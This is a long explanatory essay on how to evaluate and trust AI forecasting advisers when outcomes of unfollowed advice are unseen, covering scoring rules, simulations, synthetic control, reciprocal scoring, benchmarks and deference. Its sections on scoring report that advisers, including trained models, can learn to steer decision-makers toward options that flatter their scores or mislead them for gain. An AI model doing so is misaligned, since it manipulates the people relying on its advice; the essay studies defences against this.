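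In the earlier example, a single adviser improved its Brier score by forecasting 20% for a supplier whose true chance was 50%, which led the company to use a worse supplier. With two advisers, the company believes the more optimistic forecast for each supplier. If one adviser says 20% and the other honestly says 50%, the company still uses the better supplier, and the dishonest adviser's Brier score is worse than the honest one's by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 on average. If both say 20%, either could gain an average advantage of 0.09 over the other by switching to the truth.

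Hudson proves that when no adviser can gain by changing only its own forecasts (an equilibrium), the company takes the best action and every adviser honestly forecasts that action's outcome. Among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and advisers alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Advisers have no reason to lie about actions the company doesn't take, but little reason to forecast them accurately. A company that wants accurate forecasts for other actions can choose at random among those it would be willing to take, without risking a disastrous one.

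The result assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. If one doesn't, another may gain by misleading the company. Suppose both advisers know that supplier A has a 50% chance. Supplier B has a 40% chance, which the first adviser knows, but the second believes it is 10%. If both are honest, the company uses A and neither adviser gains. If the first adviser says 51% for B, the company uses B instead. The first adviser's forecast is 11 points too high, but its rival's is 30 points too low, so the first expects to gain 0.30² − 0.11², or about 0.08. As with solar and wind, it gains by steering the company to the option it knows more about, and the company gets a 40% chance instead of 50%.

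The company also has to commit to believing the more optimistic forecast even when it has doubts. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts works for two advisers if the company's preferences meet a standard condition. With three or more advisers, averaging also needs another assumption, such as that advisers can act together to correct a false consensus. But advisers could also act together to mislead the company. If a developer owns one of the suppliers, two of its advisers could both exaggerate that supplier's chances, and the developer would lose nothing because their payments add up to zero.

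### When the score trains the adviser

A payment influences an adviser only if the adviser, or its developer, wants the money and works out how to get it. Training on a score instead adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, whether or not the model has any concept of reward. The theorems above then describe what training would favour if it found the highest-scoring behaviour, but real training may fall short of that.

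If a developer trains a model only to predict past purchases, its forecasts can't change those purchases, so training doesn't directly reward steering. Hudson lists several ways in which a model might learn to steer anyway. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score, taking into account how making that forecast would affect the outcome. It might learn to maximise its score on old data and continue to do so when people act on its predictions. Or developers and customers might keep the models with the best scores, which could favour those that steer even if nobody intended it.

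Hudson tested the problem in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training took account of how each forecast changed the decision, so that models could learn to steer the decision-maker. Models trained with an ordinary score did so. Their forecasts became more accurate for the actions the simulated decision-maker took but less accurate over all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When a forecast for an action was poor, training pushed the model to steer the decision-maker away from that action, which left the forecast poor and reinforced the steering. With a zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept rising.

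The second adviser can be a copy of the first, which makes the assumption of equal knowledge easier to meet. Two identical copies always tie, but training still works because it is based on how one copy's score would change if the other's forecast stayed the same. In another version, Hudson made the copies differ slightly by randomly switching off parts of the network. Models that had already learned to steer unlearned it faster and more completely with this version than when Hudson only removed the reward for steering. This was a toy simulation, and Hudson names more realistic tests as the next step.

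Dividing the score by the action's probability can also help train programs. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this method to score several programs that learn while a decision-maker acts on their forecasts. A human expert might refuse a risky contract, which a program can't do, but rare actions still produce huge scores. These cause huge adjustments to the model, and averaging them out takes a lot of data. Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities would require arbitrarily large amounts of data. Collecting it is easier in simulations, because nobody is harmed when the program tries a bad supplier.

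Scoring an adviser after its training is finished doesn't change its behaviour unless the developer uses the results for a later version. But if a company renews the contracts of advisers that score well, its choice of scoring rule still affects which advisers stay in use.

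## How can advice that nobody followed be tested?

Choosing suppliers at random can only help with future orders. For the 500 purchases where buyers ignored the adviser, the company has to estimate what would have happened if they had followed the advice. It could simulate the order, find another buyer who took the advice, or ask people who know the trade. Each method relies on an assumption, and a bad adviser can pass the test if that assumption is wrong.

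### Running the other branch in a simulation

A computer can restart a simulated war from any moment and play on with a different decision, which nobody can do with a real war.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, used this idea in a programme called FOCUS. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* points out that hardly anyone had measured how often such conclusions are right. The programme therefore had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, in which the organisers could run the alternative. IARPA later reported that FOCUS had improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures.

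Few results have been published. In the poster *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues describe an IARPA-funded competition that was probably part of FOCUS, though they don't name the programme. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 what-if questions about a simulated game. Each member listed the causes that mattered, made a forecast and revised it after talking to the others. The researchers compared ways of combining the forecasts. Including people's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones improved the team's error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about factual outcomes made it 0.0019 worse. This hints that people who are good at predicting factual outcomes may not be as good at counterfactual ones, but the differences are tiny and the poster gives no margins of error.

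*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models in a similar way. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, collect taxes and fight each other. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the model a report on it, with maps and tables of each civilisation's cities, technology and money. The model forecasts what will be true at various points between turns 90 and 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues, and the researchers score the forecasts.

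To test forecasts about an action, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing in the copy and play it on. The change turns a civilisation's government into a republic in one set of games and adds 500 gold to the treasury in another. The model answers the same questions twice, first from the original report alone and then with a note describing the change. They compare both answers with what happened in the changed copy, and call the improvement from the first to the second the intervention gain. For example, if the model's forecast for something that happened rises from 40% to 60%, its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20.

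All nine models in the main comparison gained on average from both changes, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so they usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction. Some of the gain may come from simple arithmetic, because the benchmark includes questions about the size of the treasury, which 500 extra gold increases. A model could get such questions right and still give bad advice about which government to choose. To test the advice, researchers could ask the model to choose a government, then play one copy of the game with each option and see which civilisation did better. Lee and colleagues didn't try this, though copied games make it possible.

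Lee and colleagues also checked whether a model might react to any question containing an "if". They ran this placebo check on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition, not just its wording. But the switch to a republic made its forecasts much worse than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. They don't explain why this model did so badly when the nine had improved.

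Lee and colleagues call the intervention runs demonstrations, not a full test. They warn that Freeciv is a simplified world with fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents, so skill at forecasting it may not carry over to worlds with human rivals who adapt. On ordinary questions, models that forecast the game well also tended to forecast real events well, with a correlation of 0.43 across 30 models. Nobody can calculate the same correlation for interventions, because the real-world answers are missing.

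Luck also matters if the researchers play each copy only once, since a good decision can turn out badly. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against the share of games in which the event happens. With 100 replays, an event with a 50% chance would usually happen in 40 to 60 of them.

A company could simulate its own suppliers, but a programmer would have to decide how often each one fails and why. If the programmer wrongly assumed that large suppliers are always more reliable, an adviser whose advice relied on the same assumption would get an excellent score.

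### Finding someone who took the advice

A driver who stayed on the motorway can ask a colleague who left work at the same time how long the back road took. Similarly, the company could look for another buyer who ordered the same part from the recommended supplier in the same month. That order has a real outcome, but it's only informative if the two orders were alike in everything that affected delivery.

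Often no single case is similar enough. Synthetic control combines several cases into a weighted average that resembles the case of interest. Economists often use it to estimate how a region would have fared without a new policy. Here, we want to estimate how an office would have fared if it had taken the advice.

Suppose an adviser told three offices to switch to a new supplier at New Year. Bristol and Cardiff switched, but Leeds refused. The table shows the percentage of orders that succeeded.

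| | Bristol | Cardiff | 60% Bristol, 40% Cardiff | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80 | 65 | 74 | 74 |
| Summer | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Autumn | 90 | 60 | 78 | 78 |
| After New Year | 90 | 70 | 82 | 77 |

The mixture matches Leeds in all three seasons before the switch, although neither Bristol nor Cardiff is much like Leeds on its own. After New Year, the mixture succeeds 82% of the time and Leeds 77%, so Leeds would have gained an estimated 5 percentage points by taking the advice.

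This assumes that the mixture would have kept matching Leeds if nobody had switched, and that the new supplier would have served Leeds as well as it served the others. If Bristol hired an excellent warehouse manager in January, the adviser gets credit for the manager's work. If Leeds refused because the new supplier has no depot in the north of England, 82% is too high. This is the same hidden confounding as in the purchase log, except that here the comparison is between offices rather than orders.

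One check is to choose the weights without using the last season before the switch, then see whether the mixture predicts it. Here, weights based only on spring and summer would have correctly predicted Leeds's autumn figure of 78%. This check is useful because, with 20 offices to combine and only three seasons to match, an analyst could often find a mixture that fits well by coincidence but predicts badly.

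### Comparing advice with a theory

Seeing whether retirement advice works can take 40 years. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the advice with a life-cycle model. This economic model calculates how much people should spend, save and invest at each age to get the most benefit from their spending over a lifetime, given the risks of job loss, bad investment returns and early death.

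Researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write a message to a chatbot describing their finances and asking for advice. They then simulated people from age 22 onwards. For each simulated year, they took a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to the language model GPT-5.2. A second request turned the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation applied these amounts, added that year's pay and investment returns, and moved on to the next year.

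Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to the theory. More than 99% of people would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly everyone over 30 would have substantial savings. But people who lost their jobs would cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings, and retired people would spend too little. The advice also let people's mix of investments drift as prices changed. When the researchers wrote a more detailed request, the advice on spending improved but the drift remained, so some of the faults came from the questions people asked.

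These conclusions depend on the life-cycle model being right. A retired woman who wants to leave money to her children may be sensible to spend less than is optimal in a model that counts only her own spending. The researchers also set the returns on individual shares, gold and cryptocurrency so that adding them couldn't improve the balance of return and risk beyond what bonds and a share index offer. That is a cautious assumption for most savers, but an adviser who had found a good investment elsewhere would look worse for recommending it.

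The opposite mistake, passing bad advice, is harder to notice. A language model's training text probably includes many explanations of life-cycle theory, so its advice may match the theory because the model learned the theory from that text. If the theory is wrong about something, the advice may contain the same error and still pass.

### Asking experts

The company could ask three experienced buyers from other firms to grade the 400 unusual purchases in which its own buyers ignored the advice. Each grader would see the file as it stood on the day of the order and say which supplier they would use. To keep the grading blind, the company would hide which supplier the adviser recommended, which one the buyer chose and how the order turned out. The graders should work separately, so that their disagreements show how uncertain the answers are.

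Comparing an adviser's advice with experts' choices measures agreement, which is useful only if the experts are usually right. Suppose the experts pick the better of two suppliers 80% of the time. An adviser that copies all their habits will agree with them every time and also be right 80% of the time. An adviser that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with them only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, so it will get a lower grade even though it is right more often.

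Even when experts approve of the advice, the benefit may be unclear, as it was for patients in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

Experts could grade the adviser's reasoning as well as its choice. I found no good test of how well experts can do this, but there is some evidence from software.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to score the explanations that people wrote in forecasting tournaments. Over four years of one tournament, more accurate forecasters more often considered how frequently similar events had happened (a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy) and weighed opposing arguments (0.28). A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the differences in accuracy, and in a second tournament both correlations were 0.20 or less.

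Rewarding good explanations may also improve the explanations more than the forecasts. The organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged by how well their explanations followed a set of guidelines. These forecasters' explanations were about 21 words longer on average, but their forecasts were only 0.04 standard deviations more accurate. A language model can easily add past frequencies and opposing arguments to any recommendation, so a well-argued case for the wrong supplier might get high marks.

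### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) propose it for questions that no event will settle. They divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

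Paying forecasters for matching answers doesn't guarantee that they will do the research. In one example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or all skip it and say zero. Either way, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that forecasters no longer have a reason to say zero if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the research, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer.

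Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions with answers that would soon be known, such as the price of oil at the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The second group did slightly worse than the first on another measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast. This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so real outcomes still influenced the answers that the second group was trying to match. Real outcomes would not have that influence on a question that nobody can settle.

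The second study had no such reference point. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the best combination, which included compulsory masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to save more than 40,000 lives.

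Nobody can check that figure, but the forecast without a policy change can be compared with what happened. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The error was more than twice the estimated benefit of the best policies. The ranking of policies may still be right, since the same error may affect the forecasts with and without a policy. But the error shows that agreement between two careful teams is weak evidence that they are right, especially when both have read the same newspapers and epidemic models. Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the low one for contact tracing, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

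The method has a more specific weakness for the purchase log, because it discourages forecasters from using the kind of private knowledge that might have justified the buyers' overrides. Suppose both teams would put the recommended supplier's chance of success at 60%, but one member has heard that its factory is about to close and thinks the chance is 10%. If the other team hasn't heard, an honest forecast of 10% has a squared error of 0.25 against that team's median, while repeating the 60% has an error of zero. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely, so that the other team is likely to know too. In a survey after the Covid-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

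The organiser must also decide whose forecasts count as the standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. If two such groups disagree about something decades away, their records don't show which one an adviser should have to match. Using copies of one language model as both teams would be worse, because the copies would tend to agree even when wrong.

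### Checking answers against each other

Some mistakes can be found without knowing the outcome or asking for an outside opinion. If an adviser gives a delivery a 60% chance of arriving on time and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of not arriving on time, the two add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 points or more. Someone who bet at those odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the delivery is on time and 55 cents for one worth $1 if it isn't, and would lose 15 cents either way.

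Other checks use the same principle. The chance that two deliveries both arrive can't be higher than the chance that the first does. An adviser that prefers supplier A to B and B to C shouldn't prefer C to A. Paleka and others have developed consistency checks for language-model forecasters, and Lee and colleagues suggest using such checks in Freeciv by asking about the same outcome under several conditions.

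Changing a detail that shouldn't matter is another way to test consistency. Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added a label such as "I am a man". The label changed how much the language model advised people to invest in shares. This effect accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice that men and women received, and the rest arose because men and women had asked different questions. The test identifies a difference that the adviser's developer ought to be able to justify. It doesn't show which amount was right, or even that the two should be identical, since women live longer on average.

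Failing a consistency check is stronger evidence against an adviser than passing one is for it. An adviser that had swapped two suppliers' records could give perfectly consistent probabilities while always recommending the worse supplier. One that gave every delivery a 50% chance would also pass many of the checks but wouldn't help a buyer.

### Old questions and frozen sources

Testing a new adviser on past decisions avoids a long wait, but an ordinary web search would let it find out what happened. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, prevent this by saving the web pages in advance. They collected 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had answers by December, and saved an average of about 10,100 pages for each. The AI systems could search only those pages, so researchers can repeat the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score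 of the four systems in the main comparison, at 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143.

Repeating the test also shows how steady the forecasts are. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions chosen for their difficulty. On 38% of the questions, it sometimes put the chance above 50% and sometimes below. A company that asked such an adviser about a difficult order might get different advice if it asked again an hour later.

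Freezing the sources doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Liptay and colleagues found that Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, showed signs of knowing the answers, so they couldn't use the questions to test it. A system that would otherwise score 0.143 could match the leader's 0.131 by already knowing the answers to only about 8% of the questions, if these were of average difficulty. Newer models usually have more recent training data, so researchers have to keep writing new questions. FutureSearch, the company where Liptay and colleagues work, develops its forecaster on old questions but treats live tournaments as the real test (FutureSearch, *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future*, 2026).

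Saved sources can also help people find the cause of a bad forecast. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's weakest forecasts and found serious errors of judgement in 24. In one, it gave a 72% chance of a long strike at Nigerian universities, relying on a union leader's threat that there would be "no going back". It had also read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. The strike never happened. Reviewers who know the result may be too harsh, so the researchers included forecasts on which a more accurate AI system had done much better with the same sources. They also ran Opus 4.6 again and counted only the mistakes it repeated.

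The company could save its own files in the same way and ask a new adviser which supplier it would have used for each of the 1,000 purchases. But however carefully the company saves the files, it will have no result for any purchase where the new adviser picks the supplier the buyer didn't use.

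## How should such a record change one's trust, and how does it in practice?

Whichever tests the company runs, it will have evidence about only some of the adviser's recommendations, but it must still decide how far to trust the adviser on the next order. Trusting an adviser here means being willing to act on its advice without checking it first. A company can trust too little as well as too much, since ignoring a good adviser and obeying a bad one both lose deliveries.

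### How a novice can judge an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't check the facts cited or tell whether they support the conclusion. The novice may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman accepts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, but he warns that a well-coached witness can also sound quick and fluent. A language model sounds fluent about almost everything, so its fluency is even weaker evidence of knowledge.

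Agreement between experts counts only if the second might have disagreed had the first been wrong. Suppose expert A makes a claim and expert B agrees. B's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(B agrees | A is right) / P(B agrees | A is wrong).

If B repeats 80% of what A says without thinking, B is as likely to agree with A's false claims as with the true ones (0.8/0.8 = 1), so the agreement adds nothing. If B checks, and would agree with 90% of A's true claims but only 30% of the false ones, B's agreement triples the odds that a claim is true. Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Similarly, when buyers follow an adviser out of habit, their adherence is no evidence for the advice. Goldman regards credentials as a form of agreement by the people who award them, so they have a similar weakness.

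Bias is often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A buyer can't check an adviser's calculations but can ask whether its developer takes a commission from suppliers.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. For example, hardly anyone in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If somebody repeatedly gets such things right, a novice can infer that this person knows something, without learning what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are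 many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

The purchasing adviser is a harder case. It chooses between two suppliers, so a random choice would be right half the time. Anyone can check later whether the chosen supplier delivered on time, but not whether the other would have done better.

One of Goldman's own examples depends on the missing comparison. He says a novice can watch somebody treat a faulty car, air conditioner or living body and see it recover "faster than untreated systems do". The owner of a car with a flat battery knows well enough that it wouldn't have started without help. But a cold goes away by itself, so a man who takes a remedy and feels better within a week has learned nothing about the remedy. Choosing a supplier is more like treating a cold, since the supplier that the adviser rejects also delivers 90% of routine orders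 and half of unusual ones.

A buyer isn't quite Goldman's novice, however, and may know enough to judge how the adviser works. The post *Evaluating expertise* distinguishes two ways to judge experts, one from the outside, by the accuracy of their predictions, and the other by looking at what makes them accurate. The second can help when the track record is incomplete. For example, a buyer could check whether the adviser has seen the suppliers' delivery figures for the past year. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects Goldman's framing of the problem, but accepts that trying to settle the disputed question oneself is even less promising than assessing the experts.

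### Letting the adviser decide

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is too strict to define trust as believing the adviser's forecasts, so that when it says 60%, you think 60% too. Philosophers call this principle Reflection. An adviser may be unsure whether its own forecasts are the best available. Anyone who treats them as the best then assumes something the adviser doubts, and so can't agree with it about everything.

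They propose instead that you defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made using the expert's opinions than your own. They compare this to giving somebody power of attorney. The matching condition on beliefs is called total trust:

E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Here X is any uncertain quantity, A(X) is the adviser's estimate of it, t is any number, and E is your own expectation. In words, if you learned only that the adviser's estimate was at least t, you would expect the quantity to be at least t. It follows that if you learned only that the estimate was at most t, you would expect the quantity to be at most t.

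With two options, total trust amounts to letting the adviser decide. Let X be the first supplier's advantage over the second, and set t to zero. Whenever the adviser puts the advantage at zero or more, you expect the first supplier to be at least as good, and whenever it puts the advantage at zero or less, you expect the second to be at least as good. So you expect to do no worse by letting the adviser choose than by picking either supplier yourself. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust and willingness to let the adviser decide are equivalent for any finite set of options. They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than your own under every proper scoring rule for estimates.

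Total trust doesn't require the adviser's forecasts to be exactly right. In an example adapted from the paper, there are four possible orders. The adviser gives one a 100% chance of success, and it succeeds. It gives another 0%, and it fails. It gives the other two 60%, but only one of them succeeds, so it is overconfident about those two. Suppose a success earns £45 and a failure costs £55, so an order is worth placing only if its chance of success is at least 55%. The adviser would place three orders and make £35. Without it, you would know only that half the orders succeed, so you would place none and make nothing.

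If you will hear the forecasts before you choose and can correct them, you should, because you can do better still. For example, if you know that the adviser's 60% really means 50%, you can turn down the middle two orders and make £45. Total trust, however, concerns a choice made before you hear the forecasts. The post *local trust* makes this explicit in a similar example, where you must decide whether to delegate to an overconfident adviser called Alice before finding out what she thinks.

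This matters to the director, who may let the adviser place orders by itself. She may be right to expect better results from the adviser than from her own choices, but her buyers already see the advice and can correct it. She needs to know whether the adviser would do better alone than the buyers do with its help, and she can't work that out from total trust in the adviser. The answer may also differ between people. Before an unusual order, a director who has heard no rumours may be happy to let the adviser decide when a buyer who has heard about a strike is not.

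An adviser can identify the better option and still fail the test. Suppose it estimates that the recommended supplier has an 80% chance of success on unusual orders, when the true chance is 60%, and correctly estimates 50% for the other supplier. If the two charge the same, the company loses nothing by letting the adviser choose. But if the recommended supplier costs so much more that it is worth choosing only with an advantage of at least 20 points, the adviser will choose it anyway, because it estimates a 30-point advantage when the real one is 10 points.

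The company could trust such an adviser with the first decision but not the second. Dorst and colleagues also discuss this kind of limited trust, pointing out that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They prove that when trust is limited to one question, being willing to let the expert decide implies total trust, but they only conjecture the reverse.

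### How much sixty successes should change your mind

Suppose the director is considering two hypotheses that differ only in whether the recommended supplier succeeds in 60% of unusual purchases or in 50%, the same as the other supplier. Suppose also, for now, that buyers have no hidden reasons for their overrides.

The log contains 100 unusual purchases in which buyers followed the advice, and 60 succeeded. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

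(0.6/0.5)⁶⁰ × (0.4/0.5)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5.

The other 900 purchases don't change the ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about routine purchases and about the supplier that the adviser didn't recommend.

To update, the director multiplies her earlier odds by the ratio. If she thought the hypotheses equally likely, the odds become 7.5 to 1, and her confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 88%. If she was sceptical and put the odds at 1 to 4, they become 7.5 to 4, and her confidence rises from 20% to 65%. The next table shows how the evidence would change if buyers had followed more or fewer of the 500 unusual recommendations, with 60% of those followed still succeeding.

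| Unusual recommendations followed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 25 | 1.7 | 62% | 29% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 88% | 65% |
| 400 | about 3,100 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Of the 1,000 purchases in the log, only the 100 in which buyers tried the advice on a difficult order help the director judge it.

These calculations compare only two explanations, and a third fits the log equally well. Perhaps buyers can tell which unusual orders the recommended supplier will handle well, and follow the advice only on those. Suppose the recommended supplier has a 60% chance of success on the 100 orders where buyers followed the advice and 47.5% on the 400 where they didn't, for an average of 50% across all 500. This hypothesis also predicts 60 successes out of 100, so the likelihood ratio between it and the first hypothesis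 is one, and the director can't use the log to choose between them.

If she starts by giving all three the same probability, she ends with 47% for the first, 6% for the second and 47% for the third. Given the log, the recommended supplier is probably better than the other, at least where buyers used it. But she can't tell from the log whether buyers are already getting all the benefit of the advice. If they are, always following the adviser would lower the company's success rate from 71% to 70%.

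A small trial would help her choose between the first and third hypotheses, but more purchases of the same kind won't. If the company followed the advice on 100 orders chosen at random from those where buyers wanted to refuse it, and 60 succeeded, the odds would shift towards the first hypothesis by a factor of about 23.

### Learning from the outcomes people see

Few people do these calculations, and everyday experience can be misleading. By 1978, many studies had found people's judgement to be poor. That year, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth described a model of how people gain and keep confidence in their own judgement, based on how often they receive good and bad feedback and how important that feedback is.

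Feedback can sustain confidence in bad judgement when people see only the results of what they chose. Suppose a restaurant owner believes she can spot a good cook by his handshake. She has 100 applicants, 70 of whom would do well, and hires ten. If a handshake doesn't predict how well someone cooks, about seven of the ten will still do well. She may credit her method, because she never sees that about 63 of the 90 people she rejected would have done well too.

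*Belief in the unstructured interview* describes how, in 1979, the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from interviews. By the end of their training and one further year, they did not differ meaningfully from the students it had originally accepted in drop-out rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. If the school had not been forced to admit them, its interviewers could have gone on believing that they had turned away weaker doctors.

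An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute applies the same reasoning to hiring software. It distinguishes "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is late or misleading. A basketball team soon finds out from match scores whether a new technique works, but an employer waits months to learn how a new employee performs and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The article concludes that useless hiring software can stay in use for a long time because its failure is hard to discover.

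Selective feedback can also make people too suspicious of advice. Suppose buyers give up on the recommended supplier for good if their first two unusual orders with it fail. That will happen to 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4), even though it is the better supplier, and they will never find out that they were unlucky. A buyer impressed by two lucky deliveries from a bad supplier will at least place more orders and discover the mistake.

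In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), people neglected good advice even though the researchers could score every answer. Participants in three experiments used five pieces of information to judge whether potential jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could also consult a statistical formula that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. In all three experiments, they seldom consulted it, did worse than it did and were highly overconfident. This suggests that missing outcomes aren't the only obstacle, since people who are sure of their own judgement may not consult the adviser at all.

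Those who do look at advice may still give it less weight than their own opinion, which psychologists call advice discounting. This can be reasonable. If your estimate and the adviser's are equally accurate and your errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between them. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of yours, the best estimate is 80% of the way to the adviser's. The South Korean employees who moved about halfway towards an AI's pension portfolio may therefore have been too stubborn, too trusting or about right. They had no record for judging how much better the AI was, and some may have wanted a different level of risk.

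People sometimes trust an AI before they have a record to judge it by. In the UK trial, most of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice after a single conversation.

### Mistakes that people notice

In September 2023, a report found that Cruise's self-driving taxis in San Francisco had far fewer accidents than comparable human-driven taxis, including 94% fewer for which the taxi was mainly to blame. About a week later, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her critically. California withdrew Cruise's licence. General Motors, Cruise's owner, took the taxis off the road everywhere and stopped investing in them about a year later.

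Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, use this case to explain why an organisation may abandon an AI that improves its results. They call a bad decision that happens only because of the AI a counterfactual miss, and a good one a counterfactual hit. A human driver probably wouldn't have dragged the pedestrian, so the dragging was probably a miss. Misses are much more likely than hits to come to light. For example, somebody investigates when a clinic fails to detect a cancer, but hardly anybody investigates a correct diagnosis.

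They illustrate this with invented figures for clinicians who use AI to read scans. The next table gives the probabilities as numbers per 1,000 patients.

| What happened because of the AI | Cases | Cases that a review would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician found a cancer | 25 | 0.25 |
| Clinician missed a cancer | 10 | 8 |
| Clinician correctly cleared a healthy patient | 90 | 0.9 |
| Clinician wrongly suspected cancer | 70 | 7 |

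The AI changed 115 diagnoses for the better and 80 for the worse. Reviews would reveal about one of the improvements and 15 of the mistakes, so the clinic's managers might conclude in good faith that the AI did nothing but harm.

Lehner and Yeo then add the effect on the clinic. On their scale, using the AI raises the average value of a case from 0.18 to 0.40 through better diagnoses. But a missed cancer that a review blames on the AI subtracts an extra 30 points for the clinic, because the clinician appears to have handed over a decision she had a duty to make herself. A cancer that the AI is known to have caught adds only 5. With this blame and credit included, the value of using the AI falls to 0.15, slightly below the 0.18 without it, so a clinic may have good reason to drop an AI that helps its patients.

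The conclusion depends on the invented figures, but a clinic could change it by changing what its reviews reveal. If reviews revealed 80% of the cancers that clinicians caught only because of the AI, the same share as they reveal of the misses, the value of using the AI would rise to 0.25 and the clinic would benefit from keeping it.

Hindsight makes the imbalance worse. To blame a miss on the AI, a reviewer has to decide that the clinician would have found the cancer alone, which is another outcome that nobody saw. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate how often they would have been right. They describe a malpractice case, with no AI involved, in which a radiologist's defence argued that nobody could have read the scan correctly without already knowing where the cancer was. The plaintiff was awarded more than $800,000. One of their suggestions is to have some clinicians read a set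 of scans with the AI and others read them without it, so that reviewers don't have to guess how clinicians perform alone.

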